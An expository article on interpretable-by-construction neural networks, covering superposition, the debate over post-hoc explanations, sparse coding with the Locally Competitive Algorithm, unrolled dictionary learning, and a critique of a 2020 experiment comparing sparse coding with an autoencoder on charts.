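# Building neural networks from explainable components: whether people can then inspect which features the network uses

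## The argument for starting with explainable components

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. Someone who has the weights can repeat every step and still have no idea why the network labels one photograph a dog and the next a flute. Most attempts to find out start with a finished network and are called post-hoc analysis. A smaller body of work builds the network from components that a person can understand one at a time, such as a fragment of an image, a neuron with a single role or a named concept. The hope is that people can then look up which components the network used on a given input, and how strongly.

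### Five features in two numbers

Ordinary training does not reliably produce explainable components, and a very small network shows one reason why. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to squeeze five features into two numbers and then rebuild all five. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. In the toy network, the features are five numbers, some more important to get right than others. The two numbers in the middle are activations, which measure how strongly each internal unit is on for a given input.

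How the network learns to store the features depends on how often they are absent. When they are usually present, the network stores the two most important features in one dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions, along overlapping directions, is called superposition.

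The pentagon shows how superposition makes features interfere with one another. To read off a feature, the network measures how far the hidden point lies along that feature's spoke. Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is on at strength 1 also gives a reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two spokes further round. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the −0.81, and subtracting a small constant first removes the 0.31 as well. But if two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, higher than the 0.19 for each of the two that are present. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare enough that such collisions seldom happen.

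Neither of the two hidden numbers stands for anything in particular. A neuron like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is called polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues showed how such neurons arise in a second toy network, with 100 features and 40 neurons. When the features were common, every neuron represented a single feature. When each feature appeared in only one input in a thousand, every neuron mixed many. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, described the best-known example from a real network, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise for another reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the architecture fixes the neurons' axes while training determines the feature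 directions, and the two need not line up.

Adding a penalty on the hidden activations easily removes superposition from the toy network, but the network then makes more errors. Elhage and colleagues expected the increase in errors to be large in a language model, where many features are extremely rare. A minor public figure, for example, may be mentioned less than once in a million words. Anyone who wants one readable feature per neuron has to accept the extra errors or find a design that avoids them.

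### Rudin's argument and the replies

An analyst who cannot read a network can train a second, simpler model to imitate it and read that instead. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). An imitation completely faithful to what the black box computes could replace it, while any other imitation is wrong in some cases, and its user cannot tell which. If an imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a judge deciding a single case does not know whether it is one of those.

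Even a model that matches another model's outputs may use different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that this does not follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not use it.

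Rudin's alternative is to constrain the form of the model before training. On data from one Florida county, three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130-odd factors. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For images, Rudin pointed to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored prototype parts and adding up the similarities. These networks were roughly as accurate as the ones they were built from. She argued that such models are likely to exist because finite data usually allow a great many models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough set of them probably includes one that people can read.

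*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximate but argues that this does not disqualify them. Scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, as long as they keep in mind where the models depart from the facts, and interpretable models are simplifications too. This does not seem to be a full answer.

The comparison with science helps only where users know where the explanation fails, and the judge in Rudin's example does not know this. A three-rule list simplifies the world, but its rules are the model's whole computation rather than a simplified account of it.

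A better reply is that the dilemma applies to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower claim, such as that switching off a certain neuron makes a certain word less likely, can be exactly true without replacing anything. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of networks with transparency built in, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) grant that such interventions are more faithful than imitation, but object that the results are too fine-grained to add up to an account of the whole model.

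Evidence about the people who use explanations is mixed. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cites a study of two areas of public policy in which interpretable models were not necessarily more explainable than black boxes. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) disagrees with Rudin, but reports findings that post-hoc explanations did not increase users' trust and had biases of their own.

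Rudin has since both strengthened and narrowed the claim. In an August interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she said that she and her collaborators now have proofs that simple models match complex ones under quite general conditions when the data are noisy, as they are in lending, criminal justice and much of medicine. She accepts black boxes where mistakes do little harm, or where a person corrects the output afterwards, as with outlines of organs in medical scans. She said that nobody can yet build an interpretable large language model, because it is unclear what being interpretable would amount to in such a model. Her best evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, and she does not extend it to language models.

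### From readable parts to a readable whole

In *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding*, Kim, Onweller and colleagues (2020) compared a network built from small image fragments with a conventional one. They wrote that the only way to get an interpretable model is to start with interpretable components, and that models should be "composed of inherently interpretable elements, which would then be interpretable as a whole". They credit Rudin with this inference from the components to the whole, but her paper does not contain it. Rudin asks for constraints on the form of the model and for a view of how the variables act jointly, and both requirements apply to the model as a whole.

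The passage claims that readable parts are both sufficient and necessary. The first problem with the claim of sufficiency is that a model can have too many parts for a person to follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished being able to explain each part of a model from being able to hold the entire model in mind. Every node of a decision tree can have a plain description, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", but a deep enough tree will still be too complex to hold in mind. Lipton thought such trees, and unwieldy rule lists, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), a later review, makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules. Another, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), adds that a model with explainable parts must also be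 self-contained enough for a person to reason about it as a whole.

Joining conditions with "or" partly avoids this problem. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of such conditions, where a rejected applicant needs to see only one condition that was met, because any one is sufficient for refusal. This doesn't work for a network that sums thousands of contributions, because no single one settles the result. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) if the prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Even if every neuron were readable, a person inspecting the largest model would have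 far more to read.

Parts can also combine in unreadable ways when there are few of them. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, studied models of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

Here each $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly an understandable concept is present in the input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the concept's weight for that input. If an unconstrained deep network supplies the weights, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network, however clear the concepts are. This is close to a direct counterexample to the inference that Kim and colleagues drew. To make the model interpretable, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add conditions that stacking readable layers does not guarantee: the number of concepts $k$ must be small, their contributions must add up without interacting, and the weights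 must change only slowly as the concepts change, so that the model behaves like a linear one near any given input.

Even the meaning of a single part can depend on which other parts the model includes. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

The readable parts of a network may also have little influence on its output. Some of the designs that Gao and colleagues review compute the output from named concepts together with a second, unlabelled channel, which they add to preserve performance. Even if the concepts are clear, much of the computation may happen in the unlabelled channel.

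Recent work, mostly from the last few months, has also challenged the claim that no other approach will work. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, including the cat-and-car neuron. His paper, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the apparent incoherence of InceptionV1's last layer to architectural faults and weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that the neurons of language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora,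 Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are dictionaries that analysts train afterwards to break down a network's activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on mentions of the John who is credited with writing a Gospel. In both of these seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If these results hold up, ordinary training already produces many readable components, and the claim that starting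 with explainable components is "the only way" is too strong. The results don't solve the problem of understanding the network as a whole.

Researchers who take finished networks apart face that problem too. In 2023 Anthropic said it aimed to understand what each component does and how the components interact, and the step Kim and colleagues took leaves out the second part. In December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted its focus from this long-term programme towards work expected to benefit safety sooner. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the change is at most weak evidence about whether full decomposition can succeed.

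### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Part of the confusion arises because "explainable" can refer to two different properties. A network can be mathematically transparent, meaning that people understand what each operation does, or semantically transparent, meaning that each learned feature means something to a person. Gao and colleagues treat these as separate design principles, and either can occur without the other. The pentagon network is mathematically transparent, down to the angles, but its two hidden numbers have no meaning of their own. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks place a learned one-variable function on every connection, and anyone can plot each function as a curve, but the input to a curve deep inside the network may still be some mixture that nobody can name. Conversely, when an opaque network detects a concept called "wing colour", people can understand the label but not how the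 network gets from the pixels to it.

Sparsity is a mathematical property. If a model rebuilds an image from five of 128 fragments, it has a short, exact formula for that image, whether the fragments look like line segments or noise. Gao and colleagues warn that sparsity does not guarantee clear meaning, and that a built-in explanation can look plausible but be wrong about what the model does. A claim that a network is interpretable by construction therefore needs checking on four separate points.

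1. Can a person read the component? Someone has to be able to state what it stands for, and the statement has to hold on new inputs, including those where the component is only weakly active. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons had one main feature at high activation and several others at low activation, so a reader who looked only at the strongest cases would have thought them cleaner than they were.

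2. Does the network use it selectively? Kim and colleagues imagine a parent who asks which of 10,000 children broke a window. If every child raises a hand, some higher than others, the parent has learned very little.

3. Does the output depend on it as described? Answering this takes an intervention: remove the component or change its value, and see whether the output moves in the way the description predicts. A good result here is about the network only. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) notes that knowing what a model relies on does not show that the phenomenon itself works that way.

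4. How much of the output do the readable components cover? A network may have a hundred components that pass the other three tests and still owe most of its performance to whatever lies outside them.

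## Choosing dictionary atoms and training them to compete

Kim and colleagues built their network from dictionary atoms, the vectors in a stored set called a dictionary. Their atoms are small image fragments. The network rebuilds each input as a weighted sum of a few atoms, and the weights are called activations. Building such a network requires a source of atoms and a procedure that picks a few of them for each input. Readable atoms are of little use if the procedure activates all of them or picks a different few each time.

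### Where the atoms come from

In *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) compared atoms taken from a formula, training data and laboratory measurements. They use their dictionaries post-hoc, to explain classifiers that are already trained. But they choose the dictionary without looking inside the classifier, so most of their findings about atoms also hold for a network built from such atoms.

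Schnake and colleagues' formula produces Gabor filters, small striped patches that pick out edges and lines. For 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, they used every combination of 20 orientations, 20 sizes and 25 positions, plus one uniform atom for the average brightness, for a total of 10,001 atoms. Each atom's orientation, size and position are known, so nobody has to interpret it. The researchers could therefore average over 30 images of a digit and plot which orientations, at which places, counted for or against that digit.

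The fixed atoms fit the digits poorly, though. When Schnake and colleagues trained 800 atoms on the digits, the mean squared error on 1,000 test images was 0.017, compared with 0.032 for the Gabor dictionary, which has more than twelve times as many atoms. The comparison uses a single setting of the sparsity penalty and does not hold the number of active atoms equal. The Gabor atoms also all have length one, while the learned ones seem to vary in length. A longer atom needs a smaller activation to make the same contribution, so it incurs a smaller penalty. This may explain some of the gap in error, but probably not all of it.

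The learned atoms are recognisable as short pieces of pen stroke, but a person has to describe each one in words because no formula defines it. With little training data, the atoms may also reproduce quirks of individual examples.

Training sometimes produces the shapes a designer would have chosen. In 1996, Olshausen and Field trained a dictionary on patches of natural images, and its atoms became small oriented edge filters much like the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. According to *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), they were the first to show by computation that the statistics of natural scenes are enough to produce such a code. Learned atoms are only as general as their training data. The same kind of training gives strokes on digits and line segments on the charts that Kim and colleagues used.

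Measured atoms are the easiest to read because each is already labelled with its source. Schnake and colleagues recorded the mass spectra of 23 microbial isolates, 48 times each, and used the 1,104 spectra as a dictionary for analysing mixed cultures. An active atom then points to a particular microbe. This works only if the signal is a sum of known ingredients. If a mixture contains a microbe that is missing from the dictionary, its signal ends up in the error or is attributed to the wrong microbes.

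Designed dictionaries grow quickly because each added parameter multiplies the number of atoms. For ten-second heart recordings, Schnake and colleagues combined 50 positions, 50 widths, 10 degrees of peakedness and 10 phases, then added 50,000 simpler bumps, for a total of 300,000 atoms. Each recording may use 150 of them. They list this growth among the limits of their method. Even when the formula for an atom is known, readers can misinterpret its parameters. The width parameter measures an atom at half its height, whereas doctors time the main spike of a heartbeat from its first rise to its end. A spike of 100 milliseconds therefore corresponds to an atom about 50 milliseconds wide, and a reader who didn't know this would be wrong by a factor of two.

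Builders can also add learnable atoms to a fixed dictionary to capture what the fixed ones miss, as Schnake and colleagues suggest. Their own method adds an atom for each input, equal to whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild. The sum then matches the input exactly, so the classifier's output does not change. But this extra atom has no name, and the classifier may respond to it. Anyone judging the explanation therefore needs to know how much of the output comes from that atom.

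Components do not have to be vectors at all. In the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks mentioned earlier, they are the curves on the connections, and each unit adds up what its curves return:

$$y=\sum_j g_j(z_j),\qquad g_j(z)=\sum_k w_{jk}\,S_k(z)$$

The $z_j$ are the unit's inputs, the $S_k$ are fixed bumps called splines, and training sets the coefficients $w_{jk}$, which determine the shape of each curve $g_j$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that researchers can fit formulas to the curves and have recovered known physical equations this way. These networks take more computation to train than standard ones, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

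### The sparse coding objective

Given a dictionary, many combinations of atoms can rebuild an input about equally well. Sparse coding chooses among them by minimising

$$E=\tfrac12\lVert x-\Phi a\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

Here $x$ is the input, the columns of $\Phi$ are the atoms, and $a$ lists their activations, so $\Phi a$ is the reconstruction. The first term is half the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of activation, so an atom stays at exactly zero unless using it reduces the error enough. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active atoms and a worse reconstruction.

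The penalty adds up the atoms' activations. Counting the active atoms would seem more natural, but the count stays the same under almost every small change in the activations, so it gives training no direction to move in. The sum does give a direction, though it has a drawback described below. It also requires a rule about the length of the atoms, because doubling an atom and halving its activation would leave the reconstruction unchanged but halve its penalty. The usual rule is that every atom has length one.

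*Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (Belsten, Frady and Olshausen, 2026) describes the penalty as the length of a path. The active atoms, each scaled by its activation and laid end to end, form a path from the origin to the rebuilt input, and the sum of the activations is the length of that path. Training a dictionary then means choosing a limited set of directions so that the paths to the data are short on average.

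Belsten and colleagues applied this to the colours of individual pixels in 503 photographs, with non-negative activations. A dictionary of six atoms converged to red, green, blue, yellow, black and white, although training used no colour names. They compared it with two other sets of six directions over a range of $\lambda$, which is a fairer test than using a single value. The learned set had smaller error and shorter paths throughout the range.

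### How the atoms compete

An ordinary feedforward layer multiplies the input by each atom separately. The result, $\Phi^{T}x$, measures how well each atom matches the input, and atoms that resemble one another all respond together. Kim and colleagues instead find the activations with the Locally Competitive Algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues published in 2007. Each atom has an internal state $u_i$ that changes over time:

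$$\frac{du}{dt}=-u+\Phi^{T}x-(\Phi^{T}\Phi a-a),\qquad a=T_\lambda(u)$$

All states start at zero. The term $\Phi^{T}x$ raises each state in proportion to its atom's match with the input, so the states of the best-matching atoms rise fastest. The term $-u$ is a leak that stops the states from growing without limit. With only these two terms, each state would settle at its atom's match with the input, as in a feedforward layer.

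The function $T_\lambda$ turns states into activations. With soft thresholding, a state between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ gives an activation of zero, and any other state moves towards zero by $\lambda$. Once an atom crosses the threshold, the last term lowers the states of overlapping atoms in proportion to the overlap and to the active atom's activation. The matrix $\Phi^{T}\Phi$ contains the overlap between every pair of atoms, and subtracting $a$ keeps an atom from inhibiting itself.

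When the states stop changing, the equation rearranges to

$$u-a=\Phi^{T}(x-\Phi a)$$

The right-hand side is the match between each atom and the unexplained part of the input. Soft thresholding makes the left-hand side equal to $\lambda$ for every atom with a positive activation, and at most $\lambda$ for every inactive atom. The process therefore stops when no atom's match with the unexplained part exceeds $\lambda$, which is the condition for a minimum of the sparse coding objective.

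Two atoms are enough to see this at work. Let the atoms be $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, the input $(1, 0)$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The input equals the first atom, but the two atoms overlap by 0.8, so a feedforward layer responds with 1 and 0.8. Under competition, the equations are

$$\frac{du_1}{dt}=-u_1+1-0.8\,a_2,\qquad \frac{du_2}{dt}=-u_2+0.8-0.8\,a_1$$

The first atom crosses the threshold slightly before the second. The second atom's activation climbs to about 0.28 before the first atom pushes it back to zero. Once the states settle, the first state is 1, which gives an activation of 0.9. The second state is $0.8-0.8\times0.9=0.08$, which is below the threshold, so the second activation is 0. The cost is $\tfrac12(0.1)^2+0.1\times0.9=0.095$. Using the feedforward responses as activations instead would rebuild the input as $(1.64, 0.48)$, at a cost of 0.5.

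Competition turns off the second atom because the first already accounts for what they share. A higher threshold on the feedforward layer would have to subtract 0.8 to turn it off, which would also reduce the first atom's activation to 0.2. The margin is narrow in this case, and turning the input two degrees towards the second atom would be just enough to activate it.

In the colour model, people can see the effect of competition. Belsten and colleagues found that the red and green atoms exclude each other, as do blue and yellow, and black and white. When they replaced the competition with plain matching and set negative values to zero, some colours activated the red and green atoms together, and many different colours gave identical responses. They add that changing the threshold cannot fix this.

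They also found that an atom can be active on a colour that points away from it. This happens because two atoms that point in partly opposite directions have a negative overlap, so activity in one raises the state of the other. An active atom is therefore part of the lowest-penalty way to rebuild the input with this particular dictionary, but it does not necessarily resemble the input. Different neighbouring atoms could change whether it is active.

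Builders usually slide the same small atoms across a whole image. Kim and colleagues use 128 atoms of 16 by 16 pixels and move them in steps of four pixels. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) notes that without this sharing, the number of parameters and interactions would grow rapidly with image size. It also describes running the algorithm on a chip modelled on nerve cells. The chip suits the algorithm because each update is local and most units stay inactive.

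Once the activations have settled, training adjusts the atoms:

$$\Phi\leftarrow\Phi+\eta\,(x-\Phi a)\,a^{T}$$

The step size $\eta$ is small, and each atom is rescaled to length one after the update. Every active atom moves towards the part of the input that the reconstruction missed, in proportion to its activation, while inactive atoms do not move. Kim and colleagues call this a Hebbian rule, after the idea that connections in the brain change according to local activity. In the two-atom example, the second atom does not change, and the first gets longer before rescaling shrinks it back to where it was. Training alternates between finding the activations and slightly adjusting the atoms until the dictionary stops changing.

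### Identical atoms and non-unique usage

If both atoms are instead $(1, 0)$, with the same input and $\lambda$, any two non-negative activations that add up to 0.9 reconstruct the input as $(0.9, 0)$ and give a penalty of 0.09. The objective is 0.095 whether the activations are 0.9 and 0, 0.45 and 0.45, or any split in between, so minimizing it doesn't determine how many atoms are active. If both states start at zero, the LCA divides the activation equally. If one state is larger when both are above the threshold, the difference between them remains.

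Someone inspecting this network would find that it used the first atom, the second or both, depending on how the solver started. Each finding would correctly describe a run, but all three would give the same information about the input. So even when a component is readable and its activation is precise, the fact that the network used it can mean very little.

Exact ties are unlikely after training. Tolooshams and Ba (2022), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, assume a unique solution and cite a proof that the solution is unique with probability one if the dictionary's entries come from a continuous distribution. But atoms that overlap heavily can still nearly tie. If the second atom overlaps with the first by 0.995, the best solution uses the first atom alone and has a loss of 0.095, while using the second alone gives a loss of 0.0995. A little noise in the input can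 then move the activation from one atom to the other. Barez and colleagues explain that, in theory, dictionary learning can recover a true set of features when atoms overlap little, but when they overlap a lot, several sparse combinations can produce the same output.

The microbial dictionary contains near-ties by design because it holds 48 measurements of each isolate. These are easy to handle by summing the activations of all the atoms for one microbe and ignoring how the total is divided among them. Learned atoms don't come with labelled groups, so a reader has to look for groups of near-tied atoms before trusting any count of which atoms the network used.

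### Turning the solver into layers

The LCA runs until it settles, which is awkward inside a network that has to give an answer after a fixed number of steps. A close relative called ISTA works in discrete steps:

$$a^{(t+1)}=T_{\alpha\lambda}\!\left(a^{(t)}+\alpha\,\Phi^{T}\bigl(x-\Phi a^{(t)}\bigr)\right)$$

Each step computes the part of the input that the current activations fail to explain, matches it against the atoms, adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the result to the activations and applies the threshold. This has the form of a network layer, since it multiplies by weights and then applies a simple non-linear function. Unrolling the solver means writing out a fixed number of steps as successive layers that share the same weights. Tolooshams and Ba add a final layer that multiplies the activations by $\Phi$ to rebuild the input, and they train the whole network by backpropagation, the standard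 method for adjusting weights layer by layer. The weights are the dictionary, so people can inspect the network directly by looking at the atoms. The layers of CRATE, a transformer design, come from the same kind of derivation.

The number of layers affects which components appear to be in use. In the two-atom example with $\alpha=0.5$, the activations are 0.45 and 0.35 after one layer and about 0.77 and 0.12 after ten. The second activation reaches zero only at layer 21. Tolooshams and Ba restate a 2007 result by Hale and colleagues that the solver finds the right set of active atoms after finitely many steps. Their own proof shows that one step is very likely to be enough if the dictionary starts close to the true one, the atoms overlap little and few are active at a time. The example's overlap of 0.8 is well outside those conditions. A shallow unrolled network with similar atoms may therefore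 activate components that a complete solution would leave out.

Sparse autoencoders go further and replace the solver with a single learned layer. According to Barez and colleagues, the main advantage of sparse autoencoders is speed, and classical dictionary learning can still give a better dictionary in some cases. Schnake and colleagues solve the objective directly for each input, because a learned encoder has limited capacity and may fail on unfamiliar data.

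Tolooshams and Ba also proved a theorem about where the atoms come from. Let $X$ hold the training examples as columns and $A$ their final activations, and add a small penalty $\tfrac{\omega}{2}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$ on the size of the dictionary. When training has converged, the derivative with respect to $\Phi$ is zero, which gives

$$\Phi=XA^{T}(AA^{T}+\omega I)^{-1}$$

This is equivalent to the form in their paper. It makes every atom a weighted sum of training examples, with weights that anyone can calculate from the activations. With one atom, an example's weight is its activation divided by a constant, so examples that use the atom more contribute more to it. When several atoms overlap, the inverse matrix corrects for the overlap.

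Tolooshams and Ba trained a network on images of the digits 0 to 4 and showed which training images had the largest and smallest weights for individual atoms. The same algebra writes the reconstruction of a new image as a weighted sum of training images. The largest weights were above 1 for new digits but often only half or a tenth as large for photographs of objects, a sign that the dictionary did not suit the photographs.

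Tolooshams and Ba note that the theorem holds for dictionary learning in general, not only with unrolling. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a formula of the same form without the extra penalty, with $\lambda$ in place of $\omega$. This property is useful because ordinary networks have no such exact link between a weight and the training data that shaped it. It explains why an atom looks as it does, but a blend of many training images may still not resemble anything a person can name.

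### Choosing λ and the number of atoms

If $\lambda$ is at least as large as the best match between any atom and the input, every activation is zero. In the two-atom example, this happens once $\lambda$ reaches 1. When $\lambda$ is smaller, the penalty shrinks the activations that remain above zero. The first atom's activation ended at 0.9 although the input was exactly 1 times that atom, and the difference of 0.1 is $\lambda$. This shrinkage happens because the penalty depends on total activation instead of the number of active atoms.

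The shrinkage also affects the atoms. Tolooshams and Ba generated data from a known dictionary of 1,500 atoms and tried to recover it. With a fixed $\lambda$, training came close to the true dictionary but did not reach it. Training converged to the true atoms when they decreased $\lambda$ from layer to layer, or used a threshold that leaves the surviving activations at full size. Anyone comparing activation strengths should know which version a network uses.

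No formula gives the right $\lambda$, so builders tune it for a particular purpose. When Tolooshams and Ba removed noise from photographs, image quality rose from 24.79 decibels at $\lambda=0.08$ to 25.63 at 0.16, then fell to 25.46 at 0.2. We have no reason to expect the best value for removing noise to also be best for people inspecting the features, and their experiment did not test this.

The number of atoms matters even more for what a person can read, because it changes what the atoms stand for. Belsten and colleagues trained colour dictionaries of four to eight atoms. With four, the black and white atoms leaned towards blue because no other atom covered that region. A fifth atom took over blue, and a sixth led to separate green and yellow atoms. The seventh split black into brown and a dark blue or purple, and the eighth added violet and restored black. They single out six because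 it matches the colours that people experience as pure, although the training objective gives no reason to stop there.

Penalising total activation favours adding atoms without limit. Dorrell considers an input that two atoms reconstruct together. A third atom pointing straight at the input would reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, because a straight path is shorter than a bent one. If atoms are unlimited, the dictionary with the least total activation therefore has one atom for each data point, or for each direction in which data points lie. Each atom would be easy to recognise, but the dictionary would only list the data.

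Dorrell also derives a test for whether adding another atom could lower the objective. It could not if the unexplained part of every input has a length of at most $\lambda$. The two-atom example passes for its single input, since the unexplained part has a length of exactly 0.1. Passing shows only that the dictionary is large enough for the objective, and it may already be too finely divided for a reader to interpret.

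The same preference for short paths breaks up hierarchies. Suppose one atom stands for "dog" and another for "labrador", which is active only when "dog" is. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary cannot keep such a pair. It replaces them with atoms that are never active together, either one for each breed or one for labradors and one for all other dogs. In the second case, a reader who looks at the strongest examples of the second atom will probably label it "dog" and be puzzled when it is inactive on a labrador. The training objective causes this gap, which is not evidence about whether dogs and labradors are related in the data.

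### Dead and duplicate atoms

An atom that never becomes active during training stays where it started. Barez and colleagues report that such dead atoms can make up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned sparse autoencoder. They can be found by recording how often each atom is active across the dataset. Barez and colleagues give 0.01% of inputs as a possible cut-off, to be adjusted to the case, since an atom for something rare should seldom be active.

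Dead atoms can come from a bad starting position or a penalty that is too strong early in training. Builders can raise $\lambda$ gradually, or restart dead atoms on inputs that the dictionary rebuilds badly. Schnake and colleagues train with a penalty that is lowest when all atoms are used equally on average. Dead atoms can also mean that the dictionary has more atoms than it needs. Dorrell trained 30 atoms on points arranged in a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. Forcing the other 26 into use would have made that dictionary harder to read.

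Duplicate atoms can be found by computing the overlap between every pair of atoms and looking for values near 1. Counting how often each atom is active does not reveal them, because both may be active often. Barez and colleagues suggest also checking whether two atoms are active on the same inputs. This works for sparse autoencoders, where similar atoms tend to respond together, but it can fail when atoms compete. Two atoms with an overlap of 0.995 are active together only if their matches with the input, after subtracting $\lambda$, are within about half a percent of each other. Otherwise one suppresses the other, and in the usage records they look like two separate features that are never active together.

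Another check is to retrain the dictionary from a different random start. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features in a sparse autoencoder reappear, although frequent and clear ones tend to be stable and broader groups of related features may persist. Sparse coding with full competition has no learned encoder, which removes one source of this variation, but training still alternates between adjusting atoms and activations and can produce different dictionaries. An atom that appears in only one of several runs may be readable, but it is weak evidence that the data contain such a feature.

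## Measuring which components are used and whether people can read them

Kim and colleagues tested their dictionary on 1,000 charts, such as line graphs and bar graphs, because they wanted to describe charts to people who cannot see them. Charts also suit a test of readability because every element is there for a reason, which lets us say in advance what a good component should stand for, such as a line segment or a piece of text.

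### The 2020 experiment

Kim and colleagues resized each chart to a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. Each of the 128 atoms has 32 by 32 positions, spaced four pixels apart, which gives 131,072 activations per image. They computed the activations with the LCA, the competitive solver described earlier, and the dictionary converged after 20 passes through the data.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder, an ordinary feedforward network that encodes an image with small filters and then rebuilds it. It had as many filters as the dictionary had atoms, with the same size and step. The first version learned nothing recognisable, so they added random noise to the images and trained the network to remove it. Strong noise produced meaningful filters, but training became unstable after about 120 passes. They settled on half as much noise, which gave stable filters,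 some of which looked like edges and line segments.

They first picked out similar components from the two models, a red diagonal line and a blue diagonal line in each. On a sample chart, the two atoms were active only where the chart resembled them. The two filters responded to almost any area with fine detail, and their responses were nearly identical despite the difference in colour. On a single 16-by-16 patch, 5 of the 128 atoms were active, while all 128 filters responded.

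Across all 1,000 charts, they measured how much the activations of different components overlap:

| Method | Mean cross-correlation | Standard deviation within images | Standard deviation across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | 420.80 | 259.63 | 15.06 |
| Sparse coding | 29.54 | 118.35 | 89.44 |

About 4% of the activations were non-zero on a typical image, and most atoms were active less than 5% of the time.

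The contrast between 5 and 128 arises mostly because the sparse coding training objective includes a penalty that forces most activations to zero, and the autoencoder's does not. Counting non-zero responses also treats a tiny response the same as a large one.

The cross-correlations have a similar problem. Values in the hundreds cannot be ordinary correlation coefficients, which lie between −1 and 1, so they depend on how large the activations are and how many are non-zero. If two atoms are each active at 4% of positions, independently of each other, both are active at only 0.16% of positions, and their product is zero everywhere else. Equally sparse activations placed at random would therefore also give a low figure. Kim and colleagues normalised the weights to make response sizes comparable, but this doesn't remove the effect of the zeros.

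They treat sparse coding's smaller standard deviation within images as an advantage. Relative to the mean, however, it is larger, at four times the mean compared with 0.6 times for the autoencoder. Across images, sparse coding has the larger standard deviation even in absolute terms. This may be because the atoms respond to what is in each chart, as a reader would want, but a few charts that activate many overlapping atoms at once would give the same result.

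The two usage figures are nearly the same measurement. If both count positions, the average frequency of an atom must equal the average share of atoms active at a position, so 4% for one implies 4% for the other. Only the differences in frequency between atoms add information. The five active atoms on one patch understate how much there is to read in a whole image. Away from the border, 16 overlapping positions cover each pixel, so at 4% activity about 80 activations contribute to it.

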